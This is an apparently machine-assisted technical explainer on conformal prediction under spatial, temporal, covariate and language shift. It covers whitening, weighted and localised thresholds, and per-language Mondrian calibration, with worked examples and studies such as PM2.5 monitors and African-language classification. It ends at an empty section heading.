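Suppose two neighbouring sites have errors of 2.0 and 1.9, with no training errors nearby. Each error has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With whitening, the first score is 2.0. Given the first error, the predicted error at the second site is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the second score is (1.9 − 1.6)/0.6 = 0.5. Ordinary calibration would count both errors as large, but whitening counts only the first as large.

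Sen and Saha proved that coverage is exactly k/(n + 1) for any arrangement of sites, including clusters, under two conditions. The errors must have an elliptical distribution centred on zero, such as the normal distribution, and the assumed covariance must be correct up to a constant factor. Whitening then gives the errors a joint distribution that is the same in every direction. Reordering the whitened errors doesn't change that distribution, so the scores are exchangeable. The result gives up part of the appeal of conformal prediction, which usually doesn't require a particular shape of distribution.

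If the covariance is wrong, coverage differs from the target by at most

1/(n + 1) + √(KL/2).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution of the whitened errors is from one with exchangeable scores. For normal errors, Sen and Saha calculate it by comparing the whitened errors with independent errors of variance 1. The resulting bound can be very pessimistic. If the actual variance is 10% higher than assumed at all 166 calibration sites and at the new site, the bound allows coverage to be off by about 45 percentage points, but coverage would not change because every score would grow by the same factor. Calculating the bound also requires the true covariance, which nobody knows in practice.

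Simulations better indicate how much a wrong covariance lowers coverage. Sen and Saha compared whitening with a version of Mao and colleagues' method that predicts each error from the training errors alone and weights all the calibration scores equally. When the calibration sites were in a small patch far from the targets, the equal-weight method had 85.0% coverage and whitening had 90.8%. When there were no sites in the targets' quarter of the map, whitening had only 87.3%. Small mistakes in the estimated covariance matter more in that case because the targets have no close neighbours. Whitening had 87.8% coverage when dependence extended much further in one half of the map than in the other, which a stationary covariance cannot represent.

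### Fine-particle pollution in the United States

Sen and Saha also predicted the 2022 average concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) at 723 air-quality monitors, almost all of them in the contiguous United States. A model using inputs such as land use, elevation and wind speed explained only 23% of the variance. Spatial dependence accounted for 67% of the remaining variance and extended over about 460 km, so readings from nearby monitors were very useful for prediction.

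When they held out monitors at random, whitened intervals had 89.8% coverage and were 18% narrower than ordinary conformal intervals. When they held out whole states, none of the four methods reached 90%. Whitening had 87.9% coverage on average, and the two versions of Mao and colleagues' method had 87.3%. The loss of coverage is much smaller than in the worked example, probably in part because all three methods widen their intervals away from the monitors.

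Coverage varied widely around the average from state to state. Sen and Saha used half of each held-out state's monitors to compare the typical size of the whitened errors with the threshold, and from this predicted coverage for the other half. They did this for 19 regions with at least 16 monitors each. In the six regions where the errors were largest relative to the threshold, predicted coverage was 76.9% and actual coverage was 74.4%. In the seven where they were smallest, actual coverage was 97.9%. The prediction was fairly accurate, but it required labelled data from the state itself.

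### Snow forecasts for new winters

Errors can also be dependent over time. In *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction*, Fenster, Marshall and colleagues (2026) predicted the amount of water in the snowpack at 323 stations in the western United States. Removing spatial correlation from the data before training made their model much more accurate. But they converted the predictions back to inches of water before calibrating, so the conformal scores could still be correlated.

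For each day of the snow season, they pooled the errors of all stations in the calibration winters of 2014 and 2015 and computed one threshold. They warn that the exchangeability assumption "may hold only approximately" for such data. In the test winters of 2016 to 2019, the intervals had 85.9% coverage against a 90% target. Coverage by day of the season ranged from 76.6% to 93.0%.

Fenster and colleagues suggest two explanations: some stations are harder to predict than others, and the test winters may have differed from the calibration winters. The first can explain poor coverage at particular stations. At Copper Camp in Montana, for example, the model predicted far too much snow in most test years, so the intervals were centred too high. But the same 323 stations supplied the calibration and test data, so differences between stations alone should not lower average coverage, and differences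 between winters are the more likely cause.

Two calibration winters are very few, because a warm or dry winter affects many stations at once. Each daily threshold used up to 646 scores. If these had been independent, coverage would typically have been within about 1.2 percentage points of the target. If instead all the stations had the same error in any given winter, there would be only two independent scores, and the highest coverage that a finite threshold could guarantee would be 2/3.

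## Can reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

Reweighting can restore coverage when the calibration data contain the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. When the threshold is computed, calibration examples of kinds that are more common in the target than in the source get more weight, and the others get less. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It needs labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target, such as satellite images, which are usually plentiful.

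Reweighting assumes covariate shift, so the answers must depend on the inputs in the same way in the source and the target. It also requires that every kind of target input occur in the source. A change of language, region or sensor often breaks at least one of these conditions.

### The weighted threshold

Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common input x is in the target than in the source. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

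pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)].

The new example gets the remaining weight, which is w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the first calibration score at which the sum of the weights, added in order from the smallest score, reaches 1 − α. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant does not change the threshold.

The new example's score is unknown, so the method places its weight at infinity, above every calibration score. If all the ratios are equal, each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction, where the "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new example.

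The threshold now depends on w(x), so it can differ between inputs. It can also be infinite, in which case the prediction set contains every possible answer. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that this happens exactly when the calibration weights add up to less than 1 − α. With a 90% target, that means w(x) is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration examples' ratios.

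### Weighted exchangeability

Ordinary exchangeability fails here because the new example comes from a different population. Tibshirani and colleagues replaced it with weighted exchangeability, which requires the joint density of the examples to have the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g does not depend on the order of the examples. Under covariate shift with independent examples, the first n factors are 1 and the last is the likelihood ratio.

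Suppose we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which one is new. If the examples were exchangeable, each would be the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, each example's probability is proportional to its likelihood ratio, because an input that is common in the target and rare in the source is more likely to be the new one. These probabilities are the weights defined above. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α.

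That quantile depends on the unknown new score, but replacing this score with infinity does not reduce coverage. If the new score was above the quantile, raising it leaves the quantile unchanged. If it was at or below the quantile, raising it cannot lower the quantile, so the true answer stays in the set.

With the correct likelihood ratio, coverage in the target is therefore at least 1 − α for any model. Like the ordinary guarantee, this is an average over calibration sets and target cases. But the ordinary upper limit on coverage no longer applies, because one example can have a large share of the weight and raise the threshold far above what is needed.

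### An urban and rural example

Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 neighbourhoods, 80% urban and 20% rural, and the target is 20% urban and 80% rural. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for urban neighbourhoods and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for rural ones. Weighting each neighbourhood by its ratio gives the 800 urban ones a total weight of 200 and the 200 rural ones a total weight of 800, which matches the target's proportions.

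Suppose also that the model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in urban neighbourhoods and 1.5 in rural ones. With plenty of data, a 90% target would give these results:

| | Ordinary threshold | Weighted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.82 | 2.33 |
| Urban coverage | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Rural coverage | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Coverage over the whole target | 80.6% | 90.0% |

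Weighting restores average coverage but leaves rural coverage slightly below 90%. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) points out that correcting the proportions does not ensure good coverage at particular inputs.

The new example's own weight has little effect on the threshold here. A rural neighbourhood has 4/1,004, or 0.4%, of the total weight, so the threshold is the score at which the calibration examples reach 90.4% of their combined weight instead of 90%.

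The cost of weighting is a less stable threshold, because it now depends mostly on 200 rural examples. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. The weighted calibration set is roughly as informative as 308 examples drawn from the target.

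Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives a more exact formula for how much coverage varies from one large calibration set to another, which also accounts for which examples the threshold misses. In the urban and rural example, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 308 ordinary examples and 0.9 for 1,000. Coverage varies slightly more than the effective sample size suggests because most misses are rural, and rural examples have the large weights.

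A team that wants at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets could set the weighted method's nominal coverage to about 92.7%, by Pournaderi's approximation. With 1,000 examples from the target, 91.5% is enough.

### The wing-section experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the noise measurements from NASA wing sections, where ordinary 90% intervals had 82.2% coverage after an artificial covariate shift. The data set has 1,503 measurements with five inputs each. In each trial, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and used another quarter for calibration. They drew the shifted test set from the remaining half with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two inputs, so they knew the likelihood ratio exactly.

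Weighting by this ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials than it did for the ordinary method on unshifted data. When the ordinary method's calibration set was cut to the effective sample size, its coverage on unshifted data varied by almost the same amount as the weighted method's, so the loss of effective sample size explained the extra variation.

The weighted intervals were longer than the ordinary ones in that comparison. The regression had been fitted to the source inputs, so its predictions were less suited to the shifted inputs, and changing the threshold could not improve those predictions.

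### Estimating the likelihood ratio

In practice, nobody knows the likelihood ratio. A standard way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability that input x comes from the target, the weight is the odds

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / [1 − p̂(x)].

Suppose we train the classifier on 1,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs from the urban and rural example. Of the 1,000 rural inputs, 800 come from the target, so p̂ is 0.8 and the odds are 4. For urban inputs, p̂ is 0.2 and the odds are 0.25. Different sample sizes would change every weight by the same factor, which makes no difference.

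On the wing data, Tibshirani and colleagues got 91.0% coverage whether they estimated the weights with logistic regression or with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the inputs, which was exactly true of the artificial shift. Random forests don't make this assumption, but the intervals based on their weights varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. In about 2% of cases, a forest gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the team limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

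This was an easy test because it had only five inputs, the source contained every kind of target case, and the shift was designed to leave the relation between inputs and answers unchanged.

Errors in the estimated ratio can lower coverage. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* reports Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès's proof that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error of the weights over the source. Suppose the source is 80% urban and 20% rural, and someone estimates the urban weight as 0.5 instead of 0.25 and the rural weight as 3 instead of 4. The average error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the bound on the loss is 40 percentage points. The actual loss is only about 2.3 points, because the estimated weights still move the threshold most of the way to where the correct weights would put it.

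An estimated ratio can give a more stable threshold than the true one. Suppose 22% of the calibration neighbourhoods happen to be rural instead of the expected 20%. The true weights would give rural examples too much influence, but weights estimated from the same calibration inputs would correct for the excess. Pournaderi proved that using estimated weights can reduce the variation in coverage when the ratio has a simple parametric form. In the urban and rural example, it would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

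### Rare inputs with very large weights

A few extreme weights can make the threshold unstable even if the two populations are mostly alike. *Weight Clipping* gives an example in which some target cases come from a tiny part of the input space. The smaller that part is, the fewer source examples fall in it and the larger their weights become. If no source examples fall there, an unconstrained method tends to overestimate the ratio.

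The harm from a large weight depends on how many examples have it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the weight is about 21 for a small group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest. Error bounds based on the largest weight treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. But the weights must average 1, so only about one source input in 2,000 can have the large weight, and the effective sample size is 83% of the actual one.

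The rate at which the weighted scores stabilize as the calibration set grows depends on the average squared weight, which is 3.25 in the urban and rural example. Pournaderi proved that the largest weight has no effect on that rate. As long as the average squared weight is finite, four times as many examples halve the typical error in coverage, as usual. The error shrinks more slowly if the average is infinite, and for one class of such shifts, halving the error can take eight times as many examples.

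A common remedy is to cap the weights. *Weight Clipping* applies the cap while estimating the ratio, then raises the coverage target to compensate for the bias. The bias is at most one minus the average capped weight, which users can estimate from source inputs alone. Capping the weight of 21 at 5 would lower coverage by at most 0.8 percentage points and raise the effective sample size from 83% to 99% of the actual sample size. In the urban and rural example, a fifth of the calibration set has the large weight, so a cap would introduce too much bias to correct.

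### Languages

Weighted conformal prediction requires the source to contain every kind of input found in the target, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. A Swahili sentence, for example, has essentially zero probability in an English source, so no finite likelihood ratio exists.

A classifier would tell the two languages apart perfectly and give every Swahili input an infinite weight, so every prediction set would contain every possible answer. Limiting the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 doesn't help. Each English example would then have a weight of 1/99 and each Swahili input a weight of 99, so a finite threshold at a 90% target would need at least 88,209 English examples.

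Leaving out the new example's weight would be worse. The English examples all have the same weight, so the "weighted" threshold would be the ordinary English threshold, with the same loss of coverage, but the user would think it had been corrected.

One way around the problem is to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent texts. A multilingual model may place an English sentence and its Swahili translation close together, so the two populations can overlap. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) converts prompts from two domains to embeddings, trains a classifier to tell the domains apart, and weights the calibration scores by the estimated ratio. It addresses a shift between domains, not languages.

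Weighting by embeddings is valid only if examples with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in both languages. This may fail because people in different places can judge the same content differently, as with hate speech, and because a model can perform worse in one language than in another.

XNLI shows the second difficulty. Its Swahili items are translations of the English ones, so an embedding that represented only meaning would give both the same distribution. Every weight would then be about 1, and the threshold would not change. Yet for most of the models tested, the English threshold gave coverage far below the target in the languages with little web text. An embedding that also represents the language could in principle capture the difference, but a classifier could then separate the languages, and the two distributions would no longer overlap.

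Weighting might still recover part of the coverage. If an embedding reflects features that make a text hard in any language, such as rare words or long sentences, and these are more common in the target, the weights would favour hard English examples and raise the threshold. How much this would help is unclear, because a literature search found no direct test of weighting across languages. Multilingual studies, such as *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) and the work of Yao and colleagues, instead compare pooled thresholds with per-language ones.

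Weighting is much better suited to a change in the mixture of languages. Suppose a language makes up 3% of the calibration data but 30% of new requests. Its examples get a weight of 10 and the others get 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72. These weights reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the actual one. The method is valid if the distribution of requests within each language stays the same. It needs no embedding, but it does need labelled examples in the language whose share has grown.

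### Coordinates, spectra and image features

For maps, whether reweighting restores coverage depends on which inputs the weights use. If the inputs are coordinates and the mapped quantity is fixed in time, each location has one true value, so the relation between inputs and values cannot change between the calibration and target data. But the calibration sites must be spread over the whole target area. Sites in Kenya cannot be reweighted by their coordinates to represent Mozambique, because the two countries have no locations in common.

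Within one region, weighting plots by location can correct for uneven sampling. Suppose surveyors visit one plot in 100 near roads and one in 1,000 elsewhere, choosing at random in both zones. Each plot they visit away from roads should then get ten times the weight of one near roads. The surveyors know this ratio from their sampling design, so they don't have to estimate it. If they visit only plots near roads, no weighting can make up for the missing plots.

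Spectra, the amounts of light that a surface reflects at different wavelengths, are more likely to overlap between regions. But a spectrum that usually comes from maize in one country may usually come from sorghum in another, and weighting would not correct the label. A new sensor causes the same problem if its readings are shifted, as in the earlier vegetation index example.

Reweighting on image features from a neural network is even harder, because there are often hundreds or thousands of them. A classifier with so many inputs may separate two regions almost perfectly, which produces extreme weights. Using a few summary features restores the overlap, but those features may leave out something that affects the answer, such as building materials. Any difference between the regions in that omitted factor then becomes a concept shift.

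### A mineral map without pixel labels

Bernardini's master's thesis, *Weighted Conformal Classification for Hyperspectral Mineral Mapping* (Politecnico di Milano, 2025–26), used weighting to move from laboratory spectra to an aerial image. The laboratory data were 418 mineral spectra from the US Geological Survey, grouped by shape into 40 classes. The target was a 47,500-pixel image of the Cuprite mining district in Nevada from NASA's airborne AVIRIS sensor, with each pixel about 20 metres wide.

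The spectra had 187 wavelength bands, too many to estimate a likelihood ratio directly. Bernardini reduced each spectrum to one number, its position along the direction in which the laboratory spectra varied most. He estimated the density of this number for the laboratory spectra and for the image spectra, and used the ratio of the two densities as the weight. Weighting reduced the effective sample size from 126 calibration spectra to about 58, or 46%.

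With a 95% target, the results were very different with and without weights:

| | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with an empty set | 22.9% | 0% |
| Pixels with one class | 70.6% | 13.9% |
| Average number of classes | 0.84 | 2.53 |
| Largest number of classes | 3 | 5 |

An empty set cannot contain the true answer, so the ordinary sets had at most 77.1% coverage. This is a rare case where unlabelled data alone are enough to show that a threshold has failed. Weighting removed the empty sets, but coverage could still have been below 95%. Bernardini could not measure it because the pixels had no labels.

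The contents of the weighted sets give some reason to doubt their coverage. Bernardini cites earlier work that names alunite, kaolinite, montmorillonite, muscovite, calcite and chalcedony as the district's six most abundant minerals. The class that appeared most often, in 95% of the weighted sets, combines nine minerals, none of which are among these six. Judging by how often each class appeared, at most 46% of the sets contained a class with any of the six. If the same minerals dominate this part of the district, coverage must have been far below 95%.

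The assumptions are also doubtful. A 20-metre pixel usually contains a mixture of materials, whereas Bernardini chose high-purity laboratory samples. The same spectrum may therefore come from one mineral in the laboratory and from a mixture in the image. Weighting raised the overlap between the two populations on the single summary number from 40% to 79%, but they may still differ greatly in the other information in the 187 bands. For these reasons, Bernardini calls the weights an approximate correction and does not claim that they guarantee coverage in the image.

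### Weights based on distance

The weights described so far correct average coverage over the whole target. Local weights are meant to adapt the threshold to each place or input by giving nearby calibration examples the most influence.

In *GeoConformal Prediction*, Lou, Luo and Meng (2024) give each calibration site a weight that falls along a bell-shaped curve with its geographic distance from the new location, then take the weighted quantile of the scores. They describe these weights as a proxy for the likelihood ratio, based on the principle that nearby places tend to be similar.

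However, the distance weight depends only on how far a site is from one new location, while the likelihood ratio depends on how common an input is in the source and target populations. Lou and colleagues' proof assumes that the calibration sites and the new site are weighted exchangeable with exactly these distance weights. They write that this holds under covariate shift or when sampling is locally random around the new site, but covariate shift alone is not enough, because the weights would also have to match the true likelihood ratio.

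They also state the goal as 90% coverage at each location. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this with useful intervals, so the guarantee depends on the assumption about the weights.

The published algorithm also leaves out the weight at infinity, although the proof includes the new site when it normalises the weights. The omission matters most far from the calibration sites. If the two nearest sites are 10b and 11b away, where b is the distance that sets the width of the bell curve, the nearest gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so its score alone becomes the threshold. Even if the errors at all sites were exchangeable, a threshold set by one score would give only 50% coverage. Including the weight at infinity would make the interval infinite, which is correct when there are no relevant data.

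Lou and colleagues tested the method on house prices in the Seattle area. Its 90% intervals had 93.7% coverage, compared with at most 81.0% for bootstrapping, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data. The calibration and test houses came from the same area, so this result is little evidence of how well the intervals would cover prices in another city.

They also mapped temperature in Los Angeles County from 90 weather stations, using nine for calibration. On one day, the ordinary intervals all had a width of 1.15, while the local ones ranged from 0.3 to 1.5. Nine calibration stations are too few to support the local widths, although these look more informative. The new station is at distance zero from itself, so it gets the largest possible weight, which is more than 10% of the total. With a 90% target, placing that weight at infinity would make every interval infinite.

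### Randomly localised conformal prediction

Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber solved part of this problem with randomly localised conformal prediction, which adds a random step. *Multi-source conformal prediction*, which Hore co-wrote, describes the method.

1. Draw a random point near the new input.
2. Weight each calibration example by its closeness to the random point.
3. Weight the new example by its own closeness to that point, and place this weight at infinity.
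4. Compute the weighted threshold as before.

Suppose the random point is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 km of a new site, and all calibration sites within 10 km of that point get equal weight. Someone who knows only the random point knows that the new site is within 10 km of it. If the new site comes from the same population as the calibration sites, it is exchangeable with the calibration sites in that circle, so the ordinary rank argument applies.

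This argument would fail if the weights were centred on the new site itself, because the new site would always be in the middle. The random step makes the distance weights a true likelihood ratio, and coverage is at least 1 − α on average around each random point. This guarantee is weaker than coverage at each exact location, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

One drawback is that two runs on the same input can give different intervals. The neighbourhood must also contain at least nine calibration examples to give a finite 90% threshold, which is feasible on a map but difficult with many features. If inputs are spread evenly, a neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each feature's range contains 1% of the data with two features and 0.01% with four.

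Local weights can also protect against covariate shift, because if coverage is good in every neighbourhood, it stays good overall when some neighbourhoods become more or less common. This requires the likelihood ratio to change only gradually within each neighbourhood. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage* proposes combining local weights with an estimated likelihood ratio, so that one threshold accounts for both the shift and the location.

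### Several source regions

*Multi-source conformal prediction* extends the random step to several sources, each with its own model and calibration set. For a new input, the method draws a random nearby point, finds the source whose training inputs are densest around that point, and uses that source's model and local threshold. The target can therefore differ from every source and every mixture of sources, as long as each kind of target input occurs in at least one source.

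The method assumes that the sources and the target differ only by covariate shift. Its coverage bound subtracts two penalties, one for wide neighbourhoods and one for new inputs that fall in poorly represented neighbourhoods. With five sources and 10,000 training examples in each, a neighbourhood counts as well represented only if it contains almost 10% of at least one source's inputs. Neighbourhoods must therefore be wide to avoid the second penalty, but widening them increases the first.

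In simulations with ten sources, where this assumption held, coverage stayed close to the intended 90% even when the target was not a mixture of the sources. Two alternatives that combined the prediction sets from all the sources had almost 100% coverage and much longer intervals.

The test on FMoW had no such assurance. Its sources were Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. A shared network extracted features from the images, and the method reduced these features to 16 numbers to measure closeness. Over 50 repetitions, overall coverage was 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the median set contained about 7 labels. Coverage was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger.

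One possible explanation is that images with similar values of the 16 numbers have different labels in different regions, which would violate the method's main assumption. Another is that the neighbourhoods were too wide, so easy images helped set the threshold for hard ones. The test images came from the same five regions as the calibration images, so coverage could be even lower in a region with no labelled images.

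## Does a separate threshold for each language or region restore coverage?

A separate threshold restores average coverage in every language or region that has enough labelled examples of its own, provided those examples resemble the cases people will use the model on there. Because each group's labels come from the group itself, this method doesn't need the assumptions about how source and target are related that reweighting needs to use labels from elsewhere. But separate thresholds don't make the model more accurate, so a language or region where it often errs gets large prediction sets.

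### The Mondrian method

The Mondrian method divides the calibration set by group and runs split conformal prediction in each part, so each group gets its own threshold. Vovk and colleagues named it after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles.

1. Before looking at any calibration scores, choose groups so that every input belongs to exactly one.
2. In each group g, compute a threshold in the usual way from its n_g calibration examples, using the rank k_g = ⌈(n_g + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
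3. For a new input, find its group and use that group's threshold.

The proof is the rank argument applied inside one group. Fix which calibration examples belong to group g. If they are exchangeable with a new example from g, and no scores tie, then

coverage in group g = k_g/(n_g + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This argument does not use examples from other groups, so *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes exchangeability only within each group. The groups can differ completely in their inputs, answers and errors, and their shares of the data can change after calibration. If Swahili grows from 3% to 30% of all messages, coverage in Swahili stays at 90%, and so does average coverage.

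In the earlier example of urban and rural neighbourhoods, the reweighted threshold of 2.33 left rural coverage at 88%. The Mondrian method gives thresholds of 1.645 for urban neighbourhoods and 2.47 for rural ones, with 90% coverage in both. The intervals are also slightly narrower on average, because the narrower urban intervals more than offset the wider rural ones.

The main drawback of separate thresholds is that every group needs its own labelled examples, at least nine for a finite threshold at a 90% target. Regions can easily come close to this minimum. The 723 air-quality monitors in Sen and Saha's study, for example, amount to about 15 per US state. With 15 calibration examples, coverage averages 94%, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. These figures hold only if the monitors are a random sample of the places on the map.

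### Overlapping groups

A Swahili tweet from Kenya belongs to two groups, "Swahili" and "Kenya". The Mondrian method can treat each combination of language and country as a separate group, but 16 languages and 10 countries make up to 160 combinations, each of which needs its own labels.

A simpler approach is to build a prediction set for each group the input belongs to, then return every answer that appears in at least one of those sets. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) combines sets this way for groups that its algorithm identifies as badly covered. The combined set contains each group's own set, so coverage is at least 1 − α in each of these groups. However, the combined set is often larger than necessary.

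Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a method that wastes less. It assigns a number β_g to each group and uses the sum of the numbers for an input's groups as its threshold. The tweet's threshold would be β_Swahili + β_Kenya. Quantile regression chooses the numbers by minimising a total loss, in which an example with score s and threshold q contributes

(1 − α)(s − q) if s is above q, and α(q − s) otherwise.

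Increasing β_Swahili slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − α for each Swahili example whose score is above its threshold and raises it at a rate of α for each one below. These effects balance at the minimum, so a share 1 − α of the Swahili scores lie below their thresholds. The same holds simultaneously for Kenya and every other group.

To guarantee coverage, the method adds the new input to the regression with each candidate answer in turn. It includes an answer in the prediction set if the answer's score is no higher than the fitted threshold. With the true answer, the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so it is equally likely to be any of the Swahili examples in the regression. Coverage in Swahili is therefore at least 1 − α. It can be somewhat higher because the fitted thresholds exactly equal some of the scores, up to about one per group.

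This guarantee needs more than exchangeability within each group. If Kenyan tweets become more common, the mix of countries among Swahili tweets changes, and coverage in Swahili can fall.

### News and tweets in African languages

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya compared pooled and separate thresholds on two data sets. MasakhaNEWS contains news articles in 16 languages used in Africa, each labelled with one of seven topics. AfriSenti contains tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. It has training data in 12 languages but only development and test data in Oromo and Tigrinya, so those two served as languages the model was not trained on.

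For each data set, they trained one classifier on all the training languages, using short sequences of letters and words as features. Training took under four minutes on a single processor core. Accuracy averaged 87.6% on the news and 62.9% on the tweets. The coverage target was 90%. For each language, they randomly split the labelled examples into calibration and test halves 30 times.

With a pooled threshold, overall coverage was 90% on both data sets, but it varied widely between languages. On the news data, it was 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili, but 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. On the tweets, coverage was more than two percentage points below the target in seven of the 12 training languages. With separate thresholds, coverage was 89.1–91.0% in every language on the news data and 90.0–91.0% on the tweets.

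The system labeled a text automatically only when the prediction set contained exactly one label, and otherwise sent the text to a person. With the pooled threshold, it sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person, and 79.5% of its automatic Somali labels were correct. With a Somali threshold, it sent 42.9% to a person, and 94.4% of its automatic labels were correct. The share of all Somali articles that received a wrong automatic label therefore fell from about 19% to about 3%.

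That is far below the 10% that Vangala and Navya meant to allow. The system passed the other articles with missed answers, about 7% of Somali articles, to a person. A reviewer can still label these correctly by reading them, but not by choosing only from the prediction set. If the only aim is to limit wrong automatic labels to 10%, a less strict threshold would do, and fewer articles would need review.

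Separate thresholds raised the share passed to a person across all the news only from 6.6% to 10.1%. For the tweets, the share fell from 59.4% to 58.4%, as reviewing shifted toward the languages where the model was weaker. With separate thresholds, the system passed on about 85% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga but only 35% in Igbo.

These differences depend on the task as well as the language. In Amharic, the system passed on less than 5% of news articles. It generally passed on more texts in languages where the classifier was less accurate, and this relation was especially close for the tweets.

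Separate thresholds can also create unnecessary work for people where a model is very accurate. If the top label is correct 96% of the time, a threshold with exactly 90% coverage must exclude a correct top label in at least 6% of cases. The set is then empty, because every other label has a lower probability, and the system passes the text to a person. Returning the top label whenever the set is empty avoids this and cannot lower coverage.

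### Languages the model has never seen

With the pooled threshold, coverage in the two unseen languages was 77.5% and 81.2%. The system automatically labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets, but only 34% and 38% of these labels were correct, which is about as accurate as guessing among the three possible labels.

Vangala and Navya then calibrated on a few hundred labelled tweets in each language. Coverage rose to 90%, but the system passed about 97% of Oromo tweets and 95% of Tigrinya tweets to a person. One would expect this from a model that has not learned the language, because if its probabilities carry no information, its prediction sets must contain 2.7 of the three labels on average to reach 90% coverage. Calibration prevented wrong answers but left very few tweets to be classified automatically, so some of the labels used for it might have been more useful for training.

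### How many labels each group needs

Vangala and Navya also varied the number of calibration labels per language. Average coverage was close to 90% even with 20 labels, as the theorem guarantees, but with so few, coverage varied much more from one calibration set to another. The Beta distribution predicts this variation almost exactly. The last two columns of the table show what this means for a team that calibrates only once.

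| Labels per language | Measured standard deviation of coverage | Predicted standard deviation | Chance that one language has coverage below 85% | Chance that at least one of 16 languages does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 points | 6.3 points | 18% | 95% |
| 100 | 3 points | 3.0 points | 6% | 60% |
| 200 | 2 points | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 21% |

Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. That is reasonable for a single language, but with 100 labels for each of 16 languages, at least one language would probably have coverage below 85%. Using about 350 labels per language, or 5,600 in total, would reduce the chance of this to below 5%.

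Small calibration sets also create more work for reviewers. With 20 labels per language, the system sent them 17.5% of news articles, compared with 10.9% when it used the full calibration half. One or two unusually high scores can raise the threshold a lot when there are so few.

A group with too few labels can borrow some from similar groups. In *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026) place the inputs on a grid so that similar ones fall in the same or neighbouring cells, then calibrate each cell on data pooled from it and its neighbours. They prove that a cell's coverage falls below the target by at most the average Kolmogorov distance between its score distribution and those of the cells in the pool, weighted by each cell's share of the pool's population.

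In the earlier forest example, the distance between the easy and the hard forest was about 0.19. If the hard forest makes up a quarter of a pool and the easy forest the rest, the bound allows a coverage loss of 0.75 × 0.19, or about 15 percentage points, so coverage in the hard forest is at least 75%. The actual coverage is about 79%. Pooling data from closely related dialects or neighbouring districts would reduce coverage less if the model's errors are similar in both, but checking that requires labels from both.

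On ten benchmark data sets, borrowing from neighbouring cells reduced the average gap between actual and target coverage by 14.8% and made the prediction sets or intervals 3.0% larger. Berthier and colleagues measured the gap in 25 clusters that a different algorithm had found, so the test did not favour their grid. The improvement is modest, but the method did not require named groups.

### Labels from the right language but the wrong sample

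The random splits in the African study made the calibration and test examples exchangeable. Vangala and Navya also tried the official splits, calibrating on each language's development set and testing on its test set. The news results did not change. On the tweets, overall coverage fell to 87.9%. Even with a separate threshold for each language, coverage was 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. When they combined the development and test sets and split them at random, coverage returned to 90% in all three languages.

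The development and test tweets must therefore have differed, although both came from the same benchmark and were in the same language. A team faces a similar risk if it collects Moroccan tweets once and uses the resulting threshold for years, or if it calibrates a regional map on a single survey. Calibrating on labeled cases the system currently receives is safer than calibrating on any convenient data set in the right language.

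### Entity recognition in nine languages

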